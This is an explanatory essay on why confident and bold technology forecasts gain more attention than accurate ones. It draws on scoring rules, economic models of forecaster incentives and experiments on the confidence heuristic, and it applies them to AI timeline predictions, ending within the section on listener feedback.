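# Why confident, easily communicated technology forecasts spread more than accurate ones, and what this means for AI predictions

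## What makes a forecast accurate, confident or widely known

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by a future date. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2010) graded 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct, and others have often repeated that figure. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% correct. The qualities that make a forecast famous, such as certainty, simplicity and a memorable date, may have little to do with whether it comes true, and may even work against accuracy. Testing this requires defining "accurate", "confident" and "well known", because each has several meanings in ordinary speech.

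### One date and the forecast behind it

A careful forecaster usually has a forecast distribution in mind rather than a single date. This distribution assigns a probability to every possible date and some to "never". Conversations and headlines usually include only one number from it, and the choice of number matters a good deal.

*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually every mental task, which is one common meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year (the mode) for such AI to arrive, but gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. The chance reaches 50% by 2030 (the median). The middle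 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of an even later date.

The peak comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. The AI in question can arrive only a little earlier than expected, because the expected date is so near, but it could arrive decades late. Each of those later years has a small probability, but there are many of them.

"2028", "2030" and "some time in the next 25 years, probably" are all honest reports of the same forecast, though they sound different. Someone who hears "2028" will think Kokotajlo expects the event that year, but he thinks it more likely than not that it won't have happened by the end of 2028. Ord remarks that academics may hope the public will treat a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He prefers a summary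 close to "no idea when", which loses some information about the distribution but misleads less than "four years".

Two people can also appear to disagree while holding the same probability distribution. Ord, for example, believes both that there is a real chance of upheaval within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Someone worried about being caught unprepared might talk about the first belief, while someone else talks about the second.

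### Confident is not the same as bold

A forecast is bold if it predicts large or early change, and confident if the forecaster states it with high certainty, however much change it predicts. For a forecast about dates, boldness roughly corresponds to how early the probability distribution is centered, and confidence to how narrow it is. People often confuse the two, partly because the best-known enthusiasts tend to sound sure of themselves. But among people who forecast AI, some are both bold and confident, some are only one of the two, and some are neither.

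Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a forecast that is both bold and confident. In a statement Anthropic published in February 2025, he wrote that AI would amount to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". He hedged on the earlier dates but put nearly all of the probability within six years.

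Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project make bold forecasts, with dates that are early by most standards, but in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* they describe themselves as "highly uncertain" and unable to predict a specific year with confidence. In a later update they reported feeling somewhat more confident, though "still very uncertain".

Forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen can be as confident as forecasts of dramatic change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, sorted his forecasts in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* by how sure he was of them. The first under "High confidence" was that AGI would not arrive that year. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he ruled it out for 2026 and 2027 without hedging.

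Ord is cautious, at least by current standards, and unsure. His median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. According to an August 2026 summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord would not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

What counts as a bold forecast changes over time, and a median of 2038 would once have seemed daring. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "short timelines" meant AGI in perhaps ten to twenty years, which is about what many defenders of "long timelines" now expect.

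Confidence is a property of a claim more than of a person. Marcus was sure about AGI, but the same list has a section headed "Low confidence, but worth discussing", where he suggested that 2025 might bring a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. This was a fairly bold forecast for a sceptic. Ord's range for the arrival of transformative AI starts three years out, so he is about 90% confident that it won't come sooner. Comparing two forecasters' confidence therefore means little unless both have answered the same question.

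A forecaster can be very confident without being overconfident. Someone who assigns a 99% probability to each of a hundred predictions and is right about 99 of them is justified in being that confident. Overconfidence means claiming more certainty than one's record supports, for example by giving ranges so narrow that the true value often falls outside them.

### How to score a probability

Calibration is the simplest test of whether a forecaster's stated certainty is justified. Under the standard definition, given in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster is calibrated if the events they assign a probability *p* happen in about that proportion of cases. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen.

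Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. The first forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the second forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days that the second forecaster labels 50%, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

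The Brier score separates the two. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau. In the version now usual for yes-or-no questions, one takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, squares the result, and averages over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The first weather forecaster above scores 0 and the second 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so its figures are twice as large.)

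Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. Squaring achieves this. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The left-hand part is the unpredictability of the event, which nobody can remove. The right-hand part is the penalty for misstating the odds, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Brier wrote that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it would soon find that they were fooling nobody but themselves. But he also thought the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, as long as they turn out to be correct.

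A percentage of correct predictions, like those people quote for famous futurists, doesn't account for how sure the forecaster was or how hard the questions were.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. Forecaster A says 90%. Forecaster B says 60%, which is exactly right.

| | Says | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
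| A | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Lower scores are better, so B is clearly the better forecaster. But the event happens 60% of the time, and then A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.16. More often than not, an onlooker who checks the result will conclude that A knew more.

Repetition slowly corrects this. Over a series of separate events like this one, A comes out ahead if more than three quarters of them happen. The chance of that is still about 17% after ten events and falls to about 5% after twenty, with a further 7% chance of a tie.

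The correction also depends on somebody counting every case. Someone who looks back only after the event has occurred will always rank A above B, however long the series. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) discusses this problem using the example of financial crises. Nobody checks a forecaster who predicts a crash in a good year, so the forecaster looks brilliant when a crash comes. Someone who gives a 10% chance of a crisis each year should be judged by whether crises occur in about a tenth of those years, including the quiet ones.

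When events are rare, checking forecasts against outcomes may take longer than anyone can wait. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) estimates the time needed under generous assumptions. A forecaster who calls three in four elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin. Distinguishing a perfect forecast of 89% from a rival's 85% would take 2,588 years.

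One might hope to get round this by scoring the fifty states separately. Grimmer and his co-authors show why it helps less than it seems to. If a forecaster predicts *N* contests in each of *T* elections, and the errors within one election have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the measured accuracy is

*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

where *σ*² is the variance of a single error. Adding contests shrinks the left-hand term and leaves the other untouched, so only more elections will do. Technology forecasts probably have the same weakness. A person who expects fast progress in AI will make dozens of predictions that all lean on that one expectation, and they will tend to come good or fail together. Fifty hits may be closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

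Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess, and the long wait for results is only one reason. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past forecasts by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, describes several others. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer qualifies. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge because being right half the time is a fine result at 50% confidence but a poor one at 90%. There is usually no baseline for how difficult the questions were, so correct answers to easy questions can't be distinguished from correct answers to hard ones.

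For most famous long-range forecasters, nobody has a record good enough to separate skill from luck, so their reputations could easily rest on something other than skill.

### Three questions, and what could answer them

A forecast's spread is how widely known it becomes. Researchers can measure this by the forecaster's followers, by press mentions or readers, or by how many people can repeat the forecast correctly. These measures may diverge, since many people can hear a predicted year without hearing the probability distribution it came from.

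The claim that confident forecasts spread at the expense of accurate ones raises three questions: whether confident forecasts spread further than hesitant ones, whether they are less accurate, and whether one of these things causes the other. Even if confident forecasts do spread further and are less accurate, the reason could vary. Audiences might reward certainty and so teach forecasters to exaggerate. Fame might come first and make forecasters more confident. Or forecasters who favor one big idea might be both easy to quote and often wrong, without either causing the other.

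No single kind of evidence covers accuracy, confidence and fame. Mathematical models can show that sensible people with ordinary motives would spread confident forecasts more than accurate ones, but only if the models' assumptions hold. Experiments are the best way to identify causes, because researchers can change how sure an adviser sounds while keeping everything else fixed, but the listeners are usually strangers with little at stake. Data on real pundits and their audiences capture actual fame, but famous and unknown pundits also differ in other ways, which makes it harder to tell what caused the fame.

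Audits of past futurists measure only accuracy. They also tend to cover people who are already famous, so a poor result doesn't show that obscure forecasters did better. Scorecards of recent AI forecasts are more exact because many of those forecasts include numbers and deadlines, but the scorecards cover only a few years and mostly one trend. Case studies of press coverage can show where a forecast lost its caveats on the way to readers. Surveys record what the public and experts now expect, but not where those expectations came from.

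## Models of why confident and extreme forecasts gain attention

An extreme forecast can become famous even if nobody has exaggerated. It can also become famous because forecasters are rewarded for exaggerating, because a precise answer is more useful than a vague one, or because the forecast itself brings in money. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have modeled each of these possibilities, mostly for economic forecasts or trivia questions. Some of their models are about bold forecasts and others about confident ones, and several apply only if the audience soon learns the outcome.

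### The most striking forecast in an honest crowd

Suppose 100 people each estimate the year in which some technology will arrive, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. About two thirds of the estimates will fall within 5 years of the truth, and the average of all 100 will usually miss by less than a year. But the earliest estimate will on average be about 12.5 years too early, and the latest about 12.5 years too late. A newspaper that prints only the most startling date will usually be off by more than a decade, even though none of the 100 people is biased.

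Having more forecasters makes this error larger. With 10, the earliest estimate is about 7.7 years too early on average, and with 1,000 it is about 16 years too early. So as a subject becomes popular, its best-known forecast can become less accurate even as the average of all the forecasts becomes more accurate.

Real forecasters read the same news, so their errors aren't independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the earliest of 100 estimates is about 9 years too early instead of 12.5. But assuming normal errors probably makes the arithmetic understate how far off the most extreme forecast is. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors looked very fat-tailed, with huge misses much more common than a normal distribution predicts. Cooke also warns that averages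 of such forecasts may never converge, so averaging is less reliable than the simple arithmetic suggests.

The model's only assumption about the audience is that it notices striking forecasts more than ordinary ones. The model would be wrong if well-known forecasts turned out to be at least as accurate as obscure ones. It explains why extreme forecasts become well known, but not why confident ones do, since the person who predicts the earliest date may be very unsure of it.

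### Lucky records

Selection also affects which track records get advertised. If 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Those people can truthfully advertise a perfect record, while the rest have little reason to advertise theirs.

A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people get 80% of such calls right and everyone else guesses. About 16 of the skilled people and 30 of the guessers will get all five calls right. So about one in three people with a perfect record is skilled, compared with one in twenty of the original 1,000, and the rest were lucky. Together, the people with perfect records should get about 61% of their next calls right.

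Real forecasters' records show little sign of lasting skill. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) compared 38 firms' forecasts of US economic growth with the consensus, the average of all the forecasts. Four firms beat the consensus from 1977 to 1986 and ten beat it from 1987 to 1995, but no firm did so in both periods. Chance alone would have produced only about one repeat, so this doesn't rule out skill, but a large and lasting advantage would probably have shown up.

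### When a famous hit is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to whatever hint they get predict them often. So when an extreme event happens, most of the people who predicted it will be those who overreact.

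An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Growth in a market varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and any year with growth above 2 counts as a boom. Each year two forecasters see the same hint, which is the true figure plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The careful forecaster knows that a striking hint is probably half noise, so she forecasts half of it. The other forecasts the full hint. Over 1,000 years there will be about 23 booms.

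| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Booms forecast | 2 | 79 |
| Of those, correct | 1 | 14 |
| Average squared error, all years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Over all the years, the careful forecaster's average squared error is half the overreacting forecaster's. But anyone who remembers only the booms will think the overreacting forecaster is a genius and the careful one nearly useless.

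Denrell and Fang tested this with laboratory experiments and with economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal* between 2002 and 2005. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, describes the results. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Sung Won Sohn, who won the last round in the data, had correctly expected high inflation when most others didn't. He credited a visit to a California company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rounds.

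The evidence is limited to three years of one survey, and the 41.5% figure describes one person. Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence also seems too strong. A forecaster with much better information than everyone else would also predict more booms, and would usually be right. A correct extreme forecast is a bad sign only in fields where forecasters differ more in how badly they overreact than in how much they know. Denrell makes a similar distinction between sprinting, where no unskilled outsider wins an Olympic final, and trading, where one might succeed. Long-range technology forecasting looks closer to trading, but nobody has shown this directly. It would be evidence against this view if people with famous correct forecasts were at least as accurate as their peers on ordinary questions.

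Audiences can reward deliberate error when they check forecasts only against extreme outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. The researchers think the press often judges forecasters in much the same way, and point to headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" about people who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis.

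### Publicity as a prize

In the models described so far, nobody distorts a forecast on purpose. Professional forecasters have reasons to, because their firms want clients as well as good advice. In the published version of their model, Laster and colleagues assume two kinds of customer. Heavy users follow each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time.

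Every forecaster in the model knows the true probability *f*(*x*) of each outcome *x*, and also knows the number *n*(*x*) of colleagues who are predicting it. If the mean outcome is *μ*, the expected pay for predicting *x* is

*w* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *w* is a base wage and *P* is the value of the publicity for being exactly right, which everyone who made the winning prediction shares. The weights *s* and *b* measure how much an employer pays for accuracy and for publicity.

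Everyone predicts *μ* if only accuracy matters, but if only publicity matters, the forecasters spread out until *n*(*x*) is proportional to *f*(*x*). Suppose there are 100 forecasters, three possible outcomes with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a $100,000 prize split among those who predict correctly. If everyone picks the likeliest outcome, each can expect $600, while a forecaster who switches alone to the 10% outcome can expect $10,000. Others will switch too, until 60 people predict the first outcome, 30 the second and 10 the third. Each then expects $1,000, and nobody gains by switching. Ten forecasters are now predicting an outcome that all 100 consider unlikely, and an outsider would think the group disagrees about the chances when it doesn't.

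The model implies that forecasters whose employers most want publicity will differ most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who have to market themselves, differed by 0.82 points and also had the largest errors. The type of employer explained almost none of the variation in whether forecasts were high or low, so the independents weren't simply more optimistic.

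This fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. For example, people who start their own forecasting firms may sincerely hold unusual views. A forecaster's type of employer also accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Laster and his colleagues call their evidence indirect.

They also describe a simpler idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. In this account, a journalist who wants a range of opinion needs a reliable optimist and a reliable pessimist, and calls the same people each time, whether or not they have ever been right. These forecasters never have to win but must stay on the same side, whereas publicity-seekers in the main model must win occasionally and may forecast high one year and low the next.

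### Exaggeration or herding

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who each have some private evidence, and show that the desire for a good reputation can push forecasts toward the shared expectation or away from it. Suppose the shared expectation is that a technology will arrive in 2045, one forecaster's own evidence points to 2035, and the two are equally reliable. An honest forecaster averages the two and says 2040. In general, an honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*), where *τ* is the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the private evidence and *ν* is the precision of the shared expectation.

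In a contest with many entrants where only the closest forecast wins, saying 2040 is a mistake. The forecaster's chance of being exactly right is highest at 2040, but near the peak it barely changes, so moving a little earlier costs almost nothing. The number of rivals who would share the prize falls noticeably, because they cluster around 2045. When all the entrants reason in this way, each puts a weight of

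(√(*τ*² + 4*τν*) − *τ*)/(2*ν*)

on private evidence, which is always more than the honest weight.

Now suppose there is no prize, and the market judges forecasters by how good their private evidence seems to have been. If the market takes forecasts at face value, it will infer from a forecast of 2040 that the evidence pointed to 2035. But the forecaster thinks 2040 is the best estimate, and would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 2040. Someone with that evidence would have forecast 2042 or 2043, so the forecaster says that instead.

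| What the forecaster wants | Weight on own evidence | Announced date |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 2040 |
| To win a contest | 0.62 | about 2039 |
| To seem well informed to a trusting market | 0.25 | 2042 or 2043 |

The exaggeration here is only about a year, but it becomes proportionally larger as private evidence gets weaker. If the evidence is a tenth as precise as the shared expectation, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of 0.09, while a forecaster in a contest gives it 0.27, three times as much. With no private evidence, contest forecasts scatter across the whole range of possibilities, as they do in the publicity model.

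Once people in the market expect forecasters to lean towards the consensus, they correct for it, so herding breaks down and forecasters end up being vague instead. They might reveal only that they expect an "early" or a "late" date. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as predicted, though they also behaved in ways the theory doesn't predict.

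The herding result also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Talented forecasters have better evidence, so their honest estimates differ more from the consensus. A forecaster who knows this and wants to look talented has a reason to exaggerate that difference.

According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, the best studies of company earnings forecasts find that analysts exaggerate rather than herd. Forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high, and those below it too low. But sincere overreaction would produce the same pattern. Bordalo, Gennaioli and co-authors found that individual economic forecasters overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. They attribute this to how people form beliefs, not to strategic motives. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest comparing anonymous forecasts with signed ones. If forecasters exaggerate just as much when they are anonymous,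 publicity is probably not the cause.

Contests distort how certain forecasters claim to be, as well as the dates they predict. When an event is more likely than not, a forecaster who overstates its probability will usually get a better Brier score on it than one who states the true probability, so a prize for the best score on that single event rewards overstatement. The management scholars Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler studied this problem in 2007. According to CXO Advisory's summary of their result, forecasters who want to outdo one another rationally state extreme probabilities, accepting a worse score to get a better rank.

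### Why listeners reasonably want a narrow answer

A forecast that a technology will arrive "some time between next year and 2150" is very likely to be true, but it gives the listener almost no information. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), treat this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although the participants knew that the right answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, 90% of them preferred the narrow one.

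Yaniv and Foster measure a range's error by dividing the distance from its midpoint to the truth by its width. This gives 1.4 for "140 to 150" and about 0.06 for "50 to 300", so listeners who preferred the narrower range must have cared about something besides this error. Suppose a listener adds a penalty for vagueness equal to *α* times the natural logarithm of the width, and prefers the range with the lower total. The listener then prefers the narrower range if *α* is above about 0.42. This preference for precision has limits, because a very narrow range that misses the truth can have a large error. The error is 14 for "130 to 132", compared with about 1.5 for "120 to 140".

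Speakers also seem to prefer narrow estimates. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, and a typical participant would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. But people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, so a listener who treated the width as a rough guide to the size of the likely error, rather than as a guarantee, would have done fairly well.

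People may also be less sure than their ranges make them sound. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern point to a study in which people gave ten ranges that they were supposedly 90% sure of, and then estimated, on average, that six were right. On this view, the speakers are making informative guesses rather than being overconfident, as they would in ordinary conversation. If someone asks when they will arrive for dinner, "around 5:30" is a better answer than "between 5 and 8". Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, develop a related idea, in which a guess is a compressed version of the probabilities in the speaker's head. A forecast that gives a single year for the arrival of AGI would be very compressed.

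One reader objected that people are still being irrational if they give a 50% range when they understand a request for a 90% range and would benefit from answering it properly. Dorst replied that few experiments give people an incentive to answer properly, because such incentives are hard to design. Paying for ranges that contain the truth encourages absurdly wide ones, and if people are paid for being right in exactly nine cases out of ten, they have an incentive to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong. This is a fair point about the experiments, but a listener who takes a stated 90% range literally can still be misled.

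The less people know about a subject, the harder it is for them to find an answer that is both precise and probably right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers too precise for them to be confident in, even though they were free to be vaguer. Many preferred to say "don't know" when they had that option, but interviewers rarely invite people on air to give that answer.

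Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners can tell immediately whether an answer is informative, but must wait to learn whether it was accurate. Someone who makes a precise forecast about the 2040s is therefore rewarded for precision now, while any penalty for error comes about twenty years later, when people may have forgotten the forecast.

This model explains why confident forecasts gain attention, but not why bold ones do. If listeners want precision, "not before 2060" and "by 2030" should spread equally well, since both are precise. Evidence that listeners preferred narrow ranges only when those ranges predicted dramatic change would count against the model. Detail is a complication, because each event added to a forecast makes it seem more informative but less likely to come true. Experiments on competing advisers can test whether listeners still reward a confident adviser after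 seeing that adviser fail.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In all these models, forecasts have no effect on the outcome. But people decide which technologies to build partly based on forecasts.

Sociologists of technology have studied this since the 1990s. Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can become a requirement. Engineers promise a result to win support, funders and colleagues accept the promise, and the engineers then have to pursue it. In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this work, by then known as the sociology of expectations. A standard example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and later revised this to every two years. Chipmakers came to use the trend as a timetable, and each firm invested to meet it because it expected its rivals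 to do the same.

When forecasts attract resources, two contradictory forecasts can both be well calibrated. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 if investors fund it and a 10% chance if they don't. Suppose also that they fund it whenever a leading forecaster gives it more than a 50% chance. A leading forecaster who announces 80% will be right about the odds, and so will one who announces 10%. One who announces 99% to promote the technology is overconfident, but still raises its chance of arriving from 10% to 80%.

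Forecasts can also defeat themselves. A warning may lead people to prevent what it warned of, and a promise that isn't met on time may drive away the money that would have fulfilled it a few years later. Lerch and colleagues mention earlier work on this problem in marketing, where a sales forecast can influence which products a company develops or advertises. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a financial version in which analysts forecast a share price that depends on their own forecasts. This feedback gives each analyst a reason to rely more on private evidence, because the price will partly reflect what the other analysts know. But the price also stays closer to the shared expectation than the underlying value does, which is a reason to rely less on private evidence.

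Forecasters have a further motive to exaggerate when they gain from what their listeners do, as when a company founder uses a forecast to raise money or a campaigner uses one to get a law passed. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes this kind of bias in the same framework as reputation and contests. One could test whether forecasts move resources by checking whether optimistic forecasts appear before or after investment rises. If they usually appear after, they may be a response to the investment.

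### What changes when the outcome is far away

Most of these models imply that famous forecasts tend to be more extreme than typical ones, or to give a narrower range. The models of selection and publicity also imply that the average of many forecasts should be more accurate than the forecasts that stand out. The *Blue Chip* data support this, since the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms over the whole period.

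They disagree about what happens when nobody will know the answer for decades.

| Explanation | What it makes famous | Does the audience need to learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of extremes | Bold forecasts | No |
| Lucky records and extreme hits | People with one or more striking successes | Yes |
| Contests for publicity | Unusual forecasts and extreme probabilities | Yes, and soon |
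| Rolodex hypothesis | Permanent optimists and pessimists | No |
| Informativeness | Single dates and narrow ranges | No, and delay helps |
| Promises | Forecasts that attract money or action | No, but a missed deadline can hurt |

An economist who forecasts next quarter's inflation can win a forecasting contest four times a year, while someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 has to wait a long time for a result that people may still dispute. The incentive to exaggerate in order to win should therefore be weaker for distant forecasts. The pressure to be precise should be stronger, because a precise forecast attracts attention immediately and can't be proven wrong until much later. Forecasters could still compete to some extent by also making short-range predictions, as many people who write about AI now do.

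A long wait for the outcome can also reverse the predicted effect of reputation, from herding to exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen find herding in a model where the market eventually compares the forecast with the outcome. They contrast this with an earlier model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which the market never sees the outcome and managers exaggerate to look as if they know something. Forecasts for the distant future are closer to the second case. If reputation works this way, forecasters' claims should become more moderate as the date approaches and the risk of being visibly wrong increases, whereas the claims should not change if the Rolodex hypothesis is right.

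The economist Robin Hanson doubts the assumption behind these models, that forecasts earn attention by what they predict. In *On Futurism* he argues that almost everyone known for views on the future was already well known for something else, and that people without such status are ignored whatever they say. Someone who lives long enough could make three rounds of twenty-year forecasts, at 20, 40 and 60, and Hanson expects that most people would ignore even a forecaster who had done well in all three. If he is right, comparing famous and obscure futurists will mostly measure status. A fairer test would compare people who were equally prominent before they made their forecasts.

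## Experiments on how listeners judge confident and uncertain advisers

Hanson's objection is hard to test on real futurists, because the famous ones usually have status as well as confidence. In a laboratory, the advisers can be strangers or fictional people who differ only in how sure they sound. Psychologists have run these experiments for more than twenty years, mostly with students or paid online volunteers. The questions were about share prices, body weights and car accidents, not the future of technology. The research began with the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, and much of the later work is about when listeners abandon it.

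### Preferring the overconfident adviser

The term comes from Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser always leaned the same way as the moderate one, but with more confidence. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the extreme adviser said 80% where the moderate one said 65%, and both were right on 18 of 24 stocks.

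The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students also tended to think that the extreme adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls, although both advisers had made the same number.

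This mistake is easy to make. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75% for every stock and the extreme adviser 90%. Their Brier scores would be 0.19 and 0.21, so the extreme adviser is slightly worse, entirely because of the six stocks that both got wrong. A student who compared the advisers one stock at a time would have found the overconfident one closer to the truth on the other 18, which is three out of every four stocks.

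Price and Stone acknowledged that the students might simply have found extreme judgments easier to tell apart. Their third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") liked the extreme adviser more than other students did, so more thought doesn't seem to have reduced this preference.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied how such listeners affect advisers. The advisers were real participants trying to sell advice to other participants. In one experiment the advisers had rivals, and in another each adviser faced a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them even more overconfident. The same thing happened in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others.

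The blog post *Convince with Confidence* quotes a *New Scientist* report by Peter Aldhous on what appears to be the same work. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not what weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advice became more precise over the rounds. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

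These sellers were paid before anyone knew the answer, whereas a forecaster in the economists' contests for publicity gains from an extreme forecast only if it comes true.

### When listeners can check

Sah and her colleagues suspected that people rely on confidence mainly when accuracy is hard to check. Their participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to fourteen ten-pound ranges. They then saw which range an adviser favored and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their guesses. On average, confident advisers said they were 95% sure and unsure advisers said they were 30% sure. Each adviser, confident or not, was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs.

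In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs and later rated their adviser. On average, they rated confident advisers slightly higher than unsure ones when the advice was accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower when it was inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The adviser's accuracy had a large effect on how participants revised their own guesses, while the researchers detected no effect of confidence.

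The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some learned this for free after each photograph, some never learned it, and others could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far they moved, on average, from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

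| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale, all participants | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| For sale, did not buy | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| For sale, bought | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance. When participants got no feedback, confident advisers swayed them about 50% more than unsure ones did, and participants couldn't tell the advisers who were always right from those who were always wrong.

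When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, but only 35% of people with a confident adviser did, even though the confident advisers most needed checking. Declining was often sensible, since the price was high and the information could help only with later photographs. Among people who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect, but these people may have been more careful to begin with.

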